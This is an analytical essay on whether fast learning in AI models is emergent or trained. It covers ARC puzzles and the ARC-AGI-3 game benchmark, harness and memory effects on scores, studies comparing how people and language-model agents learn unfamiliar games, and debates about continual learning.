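The Foundation treats test-time training and reasoning as two forms of the same missing ingredient, but they support different conclusions about emergence. Engineers added test-time training to supply that ingredient. Reasoning models are general systems that also write software and prove theorems, and a defender of emergence can argue that nobody built them to solve colored-grid puzzles. If practice at mathematics and programming taught them to form a guess, test it and drop it if it fails, their skill at the puzzles is a by-product of that practice.

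The strength of this reply depends on what was in the training data. OpenAI said it had trained the version of o3 tested in December 2024 on 75% of the public training puzzles. By then the test was famous, and developers had a reason to do well on it.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports evidence that Gemini 3 recognized the ARC test from the digits in its puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, which stand for colors under a conventional ARC code in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code, but Gemini 3 wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning.

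The Foundation takes this as a strong sign that ARC data is well represented in the model. That seems right, but the puzzles and their color code have been online since 2019, so a model could learn the code from ordinary web pages. Knowing the code also doesn't help much with finding a rule. The slip shows that Gemini 3 was exposed to the format in training, but it doesn't show how many puzzles the model was trained on or how much they raised its score.

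The larger worry is that models may have practiced on an enormous number of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with both sets of puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally".

To see why this matters even when the test puzzles are secret, suppose that every rule consists of two steps, each chosen from 100 basic operations. There are then 10,000 possible rules. A model that has practised on 1,000 random puzzles has met any particular rule with a probability of about 10%. After 50,000 puzzles the probability is

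1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

The hidden grids are still new, but nearly all the rules behind them are familiar. The model only has to identify which rule the pairs illustrate, much as GPT-3 could identify from a prompt that its output should be in French. It still adapts to the pairs, but it has far less to work out. Real puzzles allow vastly more than 10,000 rules, though a model can also solve a puzzle whose rule is close to one it has already learned.

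Practice of this kind helps only if the practice puzzles resemble the official ones. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but training on them improved neither NVARC's model nor Qwen3.8-27B. Their puzzles look rather different from the official ones, with larger grids and always six colors.

The same puzzles provide a rough test of how far the skill extends. The version of Qwen3.8-27B that later scored 44.03% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles solved only 5 of 45 test grids from one synthetic collection and none of 28 from another. One would expect this if the model's ability depended on familiarity with ARC's style. But the puzzles may also just be hard. All 28 attempts in the second group were cut off at the 32,000-token limit on reasoning, and no one has measured how people do on these puzzles.

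The Foundation argues from cases like these that the reasoning of current models is tied to what they already know, whereas human reasoning "is not bound by domain knowledge". The claim about humans is doubtful, because people also took far longer over Dubey and colleagues' platform game once the researchers had masked its familiar cues. People and models both learn faster when the material is familiar, and the two sets of ARC puzzles have become very familiar to models. The Foundation now advises test designers to make the hidden tasks differ in kind from every public example.

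## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unexplained game

In March 2026 the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden tasks differ in kind from the public ones. It replaces the grid puzzles with short computer games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. This requires both the rule-finding that the puzzles required and the kind of exploration that AdA practised in XLand, but unlike AdA, players aren't told the goal.

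### The games

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. A language model receives the grid as text. Its only instructions are a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and explains how to enter a move.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one public game in which one key turns a container and another pours paint from it. The player has to guess that the aim is to copy a picture in the top left corner, and realize that the container must point the right way before the paint comes out.

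The designers left out numbers, letters, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go", which removed many of the cues that Dubey and colleagues' players had relied on. They also required each game to differ from the others. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

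ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 each. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, and the private set is for the yearly contest. The hidden games are harder and mostly work in ways that the public ones don't.

The Foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that ten members of the public tried each game once, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

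### How the score works

The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed on their first attempt. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the model's number of moves and h is the human baseline. To find h, the Foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how many moves they used and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two.

Suppose the human baseline is 20 moves and the model takes 25. Its score for the level is (20/25)² = 64%. With 40 moves it would get 25%, and with 100 it would get 4%. The Foundation stops a model that reaches five times the human baseline. Beating the baseline earns a limited bonus, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere in the same game.

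Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. If the model scores 100%, 64% and 25% on the first three levels and then gets stuck, its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 ≈ 0.20

The final score is the average over all games. A model that completed only the tutorial level of every five-level game, at human speed, would score 1/15, or 6.7%.

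The squaring penalizes players that try everything. In a 2025 preview contest, the top two entries both searched widely for a winning combination. The winner, from the company Tufa Labs, used a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

The formula gives people low scores too. OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which is about what someone would get for completing every level with 44% more moves than the baseline.

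Only moves count toward the score, so a model can think for any length of time between them without penalty. The test therefore measures how well the model uses evidence from the game, but not how much computation it needs.

### From half a percent to 100%

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at the March release, scoring 0.50% in the Foundation's revised figures from April. That is less than a tenth of the score available from the tutorial levels alone. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, according to Alberto.

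The table shows later scores on the semi-private games. They come from the Foundation's list, ARC Prize's *Results*, except for the last three models' Standard scores, which Faisal reports. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.16% |
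| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |

GPT-6 Astra must have completed every level of every game in its best run. Failing only the last level of one five-level game would have capped its score at 99.4%.

The separate contest for open systems ended in December. Tufa Labs won again, with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The winning systems run offline, so they can't call a commercial model. Tufa Labs' score isn't directly comparable with those in the table because its system played a different hidden set, but it shows that a team working openly on this one test can get most of the way to human efficiency.

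### What the model keeps between moves

During a game, a language model can learn only from what its harness puts in its input, and the first official harness discarded a lot of information. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) identified two problems with that harness.

One was that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

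The other was a 175,000-character limit on the history, after which the oldest messages disappeared. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens. People take about 50 moves to finish the sixth level of one public game, so the start of the level could disappear before a model finished it.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary when the history gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

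OpenAI's model scored 38.3% on the public games and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private ones, so the scores don't establish which model is better. The Decoder nevertheless compared them and reported that OpenAI's model had done better.

Chollet accepted the point about settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that all of a company's customers can use. Allowing them makes it harder to compare companies, but he considered that acceptable if the Foundation reported the settings and the cost.

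For GPT-6 Astra, the Foundation therefore published results with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses throughout a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction. The table gives the score and total cost of a run at each level of reasoning effort.

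| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. With effort held equal, the adapter added 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum.

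More effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made no clear difference with the adapter, partly because scores there were already near 100% and had little room to rise. The pattern would also fit if Astra was using the extra effort to reconstruct thoughts that the Standard harness had thrown away. Higher effort also cost less, because Astra finished games in fewer moves.

### Does the model do the learning, or the software?

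The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes a position that can reasonably be defended. Astra's weights were the same in both sets of runs, so the difference in scores came entirely from the software around them. The Standard harness does allow notes, and deciding what to write down is part of learning. With that harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, although Astra ranks above Fable in the list of highest scores. Astra's lower score therefore reflects a real weakness at summarizing what it knows, at least in the form the harness allowed.

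The other side can point out that the adapter contains no information about the games. OpenAI trains its models and runs them in its products with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness tests them in conditions they were not trained for. People would also do badly if they forgot all their thoughts after each move and could rely only on their own short notes.

A harness built with knowledge of particular games can greatly raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games, with tools that let a model search its past moves using code. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The Foundation concluded that much of the improvement came from the human designers' strategies, which didn't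 carry over to other games. It also released a harness that replays human solutions, which requires no intelligence.

Astra's adapter worked on all 55 hidden games, so it can't have depended on strategies for a few of them. The adapter stores conclusions that Astra has to reach itself. For comparison, if someone wiped the coin network's memory after each toss, its prediction would depend only on the latest toss, and it could never give either side a probability above 2/3, however many heads came up in a row. Restoring the memory would greatly improve its predictions, but the rule for updating the memory would still come from the trained weights. Similarly, the software in ARC-AGI-3 stores much of what the model needs to remember, but the model does the learning.

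That is less conclusive than it seems, because a user always gets a model and a harness together. The adapter score is more informative about what a system can do in practice, while the Standard score better shows how a model copes when it has to manage its own memory. The Foundation plans to publish both.

The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. The Foundation expects the best general ideas from external harnesses to be built into commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Researchers first prompted GPT-3 to reason this way, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do it.

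### Writing the rules as symbols

The Foundation's study of earlier failures examined 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what a single action did but failed to combine their observations. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never connected these facts with the picture it was supposed to copy.

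The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 thought one game might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted its moves on that assumption. Its prior expectations misled it, much as Qwen3's had when the worst arm of a bandit was named "Highest".

Claude Opus 5 sometimes translated a game into algebra, and wrote equations for reflections without any prompting to do so. Astra went further, according to ARC Prize. It described how a game worked as a set of logical rules, and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of the situation and planning moves. For a game like the one with the paint, such notes might look like this (the example is made up):

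```
dir = N, E, S or W
K1: dir -> next clockwise
K2: side[dir] = red
goal: side = picture
now: dir = N, picture = red on E only
plan: K1, K2
```

A player with these rules can test a plan without making a move. The player uses the first few moves to find out what K1 and K2 do, and then needs only two more. The rules also take up far less space than dozens of 4,096-cell screens, so they are easy to reuse on the next level.

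Astra used fewer moves than the median person tested on 96% of levels. This figure almost certainly comes from the runs with the Provider Adapter, since a model that efficient would score far more than 62.7%. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra used 51.7% fewer moves than people on average.

It is hard to say how much the notation contributed, because the Foundation observed it in Astra's runs but did not test what happens without it. Opus 5 used algebra too and scored half as much as Astra with the Standard harness, so writing in symbols is not enough. The model also has to get the rules right and choose moves that reveal them.

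The comparison with people also has limits. The testers received $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they used, so they had little reason to save moves. Pressing a key to see what it does is quick for a person, while thinking for five minutes first would be tiresome. A model faces a different tradeoff because the score doesn't penalize thinking. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but its run at high effort with the adapter cost about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus the bonuses, or roughly $20 per game at most.

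### What the developers have not published

Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that came from practice on similar games. OpenAI has said that it trains its models to reason privately before acting, with their earlier reasoning still available to them and long histories summarized, but that doesn't tell us which tasks the models practised. Anthropic had not explained Claude Opus 5's gain when The Decoder examined it in July.

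Developers of the newer models could have trained for the test, because its format was public by then. As with the earlier puzzles, they could have generated huge numbers of similar games for a model to practise on. The unfamiliar mechanics of the hidden games offer only limited protection against that. AdA's training shows that such practice can produce real adaptation within an episode, though only in tasks built from familiar parts.

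Alternatively, the skill could be a by-product of training for commercial work, such as finding bugs in large programs, which would bring it much closer to strict emergence. The score could be the same in either case.

The best outside evidence comes from Guanghan Ning's Witness, another private test made up of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on data specific to the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

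Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result might be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower overall score. Since Opus 5 improved on Witness as a whole, he wanted detailed results from other unfamiliar tasks before judging how broad its progress was. Ning later agreed that there were broader gains but stressed that they were much smaller. A mixture of general improvement and targeted practice would explain the results on both tests, but the proportions can't be estimated from the evidence.

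AI systems probably had some of this ability before anyone could have trained them for the full test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent that kept its confirmed knowledge in a file and scored 43.9% on the public games on 9 April, about two weeks after their release. That left little time to train a model on them. But the agent's developers reported the score themselves and could adapt their software to games they had seen, and the Foundation had shown three games in the format as early as the previous July.

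Models that did well on the earlier puzzles did not reliably do well on the games. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar gap, with 92.5% and 7.78%. Heavy practice on puzzles may have given these models a narrow skill. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, part of the gap came from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning between moves. This does not affect puzzle scores, because a puzzle needs only one answer.

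The Foundation intended its official scores to discount gains from direct targeting "to the extent possible", but without a record of what the models practised, it can't tell how large the discount should be. Anyone can inspect the winning systems in the open contest, but their builders designed them to win at ARC-AGI-3, so we can't learn from them whether the ability emerges without being designed in.

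### Why the Foundation does not call it AGI

The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency part of the definition on one family of games. The Foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. The Next Web presents these statements as rejecting the conclusion OpenAI had drawn from the score.

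According to Dreamina's *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?*, part of the Foundation's reasoning is that the games are deterministic and bounded. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can learn what a key does from one careful trial. Outside such games, an action may work seven times out of ten, other people may interfere, and the relevant facts may not be on any screen. The games also have a definite end, and nothing in them changes while the player is thinking.

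GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, but it explored poorly in *Explore or Confirm?*, where it had to take noisy measurements. That experiment used the model's lowest reasoning setting, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model that explores a predictable game efficiently may not do so when the evidence is unreliable.

With the adapter, Astra matched human efficiency on the hidden games, which the Foundation had said would count as beating ARC-AGI-3. One could object that the Foundation is now changing its standard, but it never equated beating the test with reaching AGI. It designs each test to measure a remaining gap between people and machines, and expects to need a new one when a gap closes. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

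## People and language-model agents learning the same games

ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people by counting moves, but two players can finish a level in the same number of moves after learning in different ways. Several studies from 2026 followed people and language-model agents through the same games to see how their learning differs. Liu and Warrier (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 people to think aloud while they played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Both people and agents often tested specific guesses, but people were more likely to explore without a guess to test. This difference may partly reflect the method, since models write out their reasoning at length and people thinking aloud may leave some guesses unspoken.

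### Games made of colored squares

Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, used records of 32 people who each learned six simple games in a brain scanner. The games come from the set Tsividis and colleagues chose for EMPA. In one, the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding monsters. In another, the player digs tunnels so that a line of walking creatures doesn't fall into pits. Every object is a colored square with an abstract symbol, and players have to discover the rules. Each game has nine levels, and later levels add new rules.

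Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games as text. On each turn, a model received the colors and positions of the objects, along with its full history of observations, actions and reasoning. In the key-and-door game, DeepSeek V3.2 first had to work out which object it controlled. It moved up, saw that the dark blue object had moved, and concluded that this was the player. After its first win, it inferred that it had to carry the orange object to the green one. Later it touched a gold object and died, so it gave up the idea that gold was treasure.

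| Player | Share of all levels won | Average share in the game-by-game results | Typical steps to a first win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 76% | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 87% | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 59% | 82% | 121 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 55% | 80% | 78 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 11% | 50% | 61 |
| EMPA | 64% | 54% | 312 |
| DDQN | 28% | 47% | 4,657 |

The last column shows the average of the medians for each game. By this measure, most of the language models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. DDQN, a close relative of the DQN that played Frostbite, typically needed 10 to 100 times as many. In the key-and-door game, its median was 23,940 steps, compared with 62 for people.

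Botos and colleagues don't explain why the two columns of win rates differ, but the second probably counts only the levels a model reached. Each model played 12 runs of nine levels and had to win a level twice in a row before moving on. A run ended when the model ran out of moves, so it could include at most one level that the model tried and never won. The smallest Qwen model won 12 levels in its 12 runs. If it got stuck once in each run, its win rate on the levels it reached was 12/24, or 50%, which matches the table. The first column gives a better idea of how much each model could learn.

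The first column is unfair to the models in a different way. People had 60 seconds for each level and then moved on whether or not they had won, so getting stuck on one level didn't prevent them from winning later ones. When Botos and colleagues truncated the human records to match the models' rule, the best models advanced through the levels about as quickly as people did.

The step counts have a similar problem because they leave out levels that a player never won. The smallest Qwen model has the lowest figure in the table, but only because it won so few levels, and those were probably the easy ones.

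People and models differed more after the first win. People's next wins on the same level took a median of 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated the exact route of their first win, even when they had already described a shorter one in their reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did it.

People and models played the same levels, with the same available moves and hidden rules. But people had to react to moving objects in real time, while the models could think for any length of time before each move. The models also received exact coordinates as input, and their instructions included a general description of such games and hints about discovering rules.

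### What the brain recordings measure

Botos and colleagues also showed the models what the human players had seen, moment by moment, and used the models' activations to predict brain activity in 21 of the players. In the brain's visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest language models and below 0.015 for the best reinforcement-learning program. Language models with random weights did more than six times worse than trained ones, so the result depends on what the models learned.

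A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal, although brain scans are noisy and studies of people listening to stories have found correlations of a similar size. A more serious limitation is that the predictions hardly changed when the researchers told the models the rules of the game or removed 90% of the history. If the predictions reflected learning, they should have changed more, because someone who has learned the rules should see the game differently from someone who hasn't.

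Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how the models represent the current situation, not how the models learn or plan. In their abstract, they nevertheless call reasoning models "compelling computational accounts of human learning". The step counts support that claim better than the brain recordings do.

### Twenty text games with unlikely rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with rules that players are unlikely to guess. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. Players choose actions from a list, read what happens and receive a score at the end of each episode. They play five episodes of each game, except for the five hardest games, which they play for ten episodes each. Ten of the games are the same in every episode. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change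 between episodes, but the rules don't.

The researchers tested 11 models in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding harness, and some of them in other software too. They also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. They measured learning as the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few. For example, a player who scores 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70 has a gain of 65 − 25 = 40. In the table, 100 is the best possible score or an estimate of it.

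| Player | Highest score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between episodes | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

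Li and colleagues emphasize that the best people scored higher than any agent. But the first row combines scores from up to 20 people, whom the researchers picked for their high scores on each game, while each agent's figure is an average of three attempts without such selection. The average participant scored lower than all but one of the 31 combinations of model and software.

The average may understate what people can do, because some of the students seem to have lost interest. In a game about predicting the output of an unknown machine, one of the two best players ran 40 tests in the first episode and none in the last. The students received a bonus only for the highest scores.

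Claude Opus 5 without memory also scored higher than the average person, so part of the agents' lead doesn't come from learning between episodes. But its results did not improve over time, which suggests that the other agents' gains came from experience.

The students and agents used the same text interface, but the students could not use code or AI tools. OpenCode lets a model write and run programs, which was a large advantage on some games. In the machine game, one agent used a program to work out the machine's hidden formula and scored 100 in each of its last two episodes.

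Games that change between episodes test whether an agent has learned a rule or only an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when a game stayed the same and by 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points, respectively. In the promotion game, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicated what that boss liked, so it could often please a new boss immediately. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored less than half as much. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison with people.

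### After a bad episode

Li and colleagues also found that after a drop in score, people's next score beat all their earlier ones in 33% of cases, compared with 22% for agents. Agents also repeated more of their previous actions. The average similarity between consecutive episodes was 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people, where 1 means the two sequences of actions were identical.

The difference in recovery is weak evidence. People's scores fell only 39 times, and they recovered from 13 of those falls. At the agents' rate, they would have recovered from eight or nine. The figures cover only the top three players on each of the ten games that stayed the same. Selecting players by highest score favors those who recovered well. Someone who scores 40, 30 and then 70 is more likely to be in the top three than someone who scores 40, 30 and then 35, and only the first counts as a recovery.

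This comparison also left out the best available agents. It used six versions of Opus 5 that differed in how they remembered earlier episodes, including the one with no memory, and none of them used OpenCode or Claude Code.

The records of individual games do show agents that stopped exploring too early. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent tried to combine jade with opal and got slag. The agent's software then rewrote its instructions to forbid all combinations of advanced gems, including one that would have worked. The agent scored 83 of a possible 791 points. It resembles the language models that gave up on the best arm of a bandit after an unlucky start, except that a written rule prevented it from correcting its mistake.

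Keeping a full record of earlier episodes avoids this problem, since the agent can reconsider the evidence. With the model Kimi K3, putting the full record in the prompt worked better overall than any method that turned it into lessons. With Opus 5, however, two of those methods scored higher than the full record did.

### Learning false facts quickly

An agent can also appear to learn much faster than it does. In *Sensi*, Arjmandi (2026) built an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that studies one topic at a time, starting with what each action does, then how actions affect its energy, and finally how to win. After each move, a language model rates the agent's understanding from 1 to 10. Once the rating reaches 8, the agent treats its notes on the topic as established facts and moves on to the next.

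The agent completed all three topics in about 32 actions but won no levels. The model that compared successive screens often described them wrongly, for instance by reporting a move left as a move right. The judge checked only whether the notes were consistent, so it passed false notes that agreed with each other. The agent then treated these notes as facts when studying the next topic. An earlier version without the list of topics or the judge had won two levels, though it used a different model.

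Arjmandi claims that the new version learned 50 to 94 times more efficiently than a rival system, based on reports that the rival needed 1,600 to 3,000 actions per game. The comparison treats finishing the list of topics as learning the game. By that standard, an agent with a more generous judge could finish in three actions and count as ten times as efficient as the new version. Chollet's definition avoids this problem by measuring how much experience a learner needs to reach a fixed level of skill.

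Arjmandi blames the agent's perception and considers the rest of the design sound. Better perception would help, but the judge would still accept any consistent explanation. *Twin* (2026) describes an agent that writes its theory of a game as a program and checks the program's predictions against what happens. On the ARC-AGI-3 measure of action efficiency, the same language model scored 7.8% when it played directly, 61.1% in an ordinary coding harness and 93.3% with the program added. The same model can therefore seem to learn very slowly or nearly as fast as a person, depending on the harness, so none of these comparisons measures the model alone.

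### Which games people still learn faster

The best agents now learn many unfamiliar games in as few moves or episodes as the average person, or fewer. They do especially well when the game does not advance until they act, the feedback is reliable, and success depends on keeping exact records, carrying out long sequences of actions, or calculating. This fits GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games have all these features. People still need far less text and computation, and neither *Reason to Play* nor *Learn2Play Bench* penalizes the models for using more.

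People did clearly better than the language models in some of the colored-square games, including the one with the walking creatures and one where the player has to keep a crowd of citizens calm while escaping a pursuer. Both games require the player to anticipate characters that move on their own, and the models did far worse on them even without a clock. Botos and colleagues tested only open models, so stronger commercial models might do better.

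The best people also beat the agents on some games that require finding a new strategy. On the gem game, the top player scored 99.9, while Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code averaged 93.9 and GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode averaged 38.0. The wide gap between the two agents suggests that language models can do well at the game, but that finding the right combinations depends heavily on the model, the harness and luck.

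### Model size and emergence

In the Qwen family, the average win rate in the game-by-game results rose from 50% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest, with the three sizes in between all at 75% or 76%. The difference is much greater when measured over all levels, where the smallest model scored 11% and the largest 55%.

Most of that difference disappeared when Botos and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and left only past observations and actions in the prompt. The largest Qwen model's score fell from 55% to 19%. No model scored below 13%, so the smallest one did slightly better without reasoning than with it. Size therefore seems to have helped mainly by making the models' reasoning more useful.

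This is only limited support for the idea that fast learning emerges with scale. As with the ARC puzzles, the ability could be a by-product of practice at mathematics and programming. But the developers may also have trained the models on interactive games, and larger models may have gained more from that training. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control for what the models already knew from training.

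The number of weights is also an imperfect measure of size. The Qwen model with 35 billion weights uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, yet it did much better than the 9-billion-weight model, which uses all of its weights. Researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same known material, with and without interactive games, to separate the effect of size from the effect of practice.

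## Learning that outlasts the episode

In the text games with unlikely rules, Claude Opus 5 improved from one episode to the next only when its software saved something from earlier episodes. People remember much of what they learn without trying, but a language model with fixed weights loses everything it learned in an episode when the episode ends, unless a program stores it.

### The case that this is the main gap

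The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) spent over 100 hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, find clips and help write essays, and he rated the results 5 out of 10. He complained that "LLMs don't get better over time the way a human would". He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to a new student who has never played.

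Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he rejected a model's paragraphs and showed it his own versions, its later suggestions improved, but the improvement was gone in the next session. He therefore still paid a person to do work that a model could technically do. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person, for any office work.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, applied the point to the definition of general intelligence. If the term means being able to do every job already, he told Patel in November 2025, then "a human being is not an AGI". People lack most of the knowledge they would need and "rely on continual learning" instead. He imagines a superintelligence as something like an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This is close to Chollet's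 definition, but it also requires that what the learner picks up should accumulate.

Sutskever's deeper complaint is that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He argues that evolution might explain why people learn quickly to see and move, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so people must have a better way of learning. This inference is weakened by the possibility that programming draws on much older abilities, such as language and planning. The game experiments of 2026 are also evidence against a sweeping version of the complaint, since the best agents learned many unfamiliar games as quickly as the average player, but they don't show that agents can accumulate what they learn. Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

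Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ten abilities worth 10 points each, one of which is storing new information in long-term memory. A tester might ask for the name of someone the system met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel it read last week, or an address mentioned earlier in the day. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 overall, but both it and GPT-4 scored zero on every part of this ability, a condition the researchers call "amnesia".

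How much a zero lowers the overall score depends on how the scores are averaged. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights and doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies scores together, so any very low score sharply reduces the result. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, and their geometric mean, with the zero replaced by a tiny number, is 1.9. The geometric mean suits anyone who thinks that a missing memory severely impairs everything else, but the result is not evidence for that assumption.

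Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than any of them. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They reason that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need correcting. That is a good argument for learning during use, but an agent could make the corrections in its context or notes as well as in its weights.

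### Longer episodes

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubts that the gap needs a special solution. He told Patel in February 2026 that broad training plus a million-token context may be enough. He said trained models are "very good at learning and adapting within that context", and he considers longer contexts an engineering problem. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, reports that he finds the difference between human and machine learning an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

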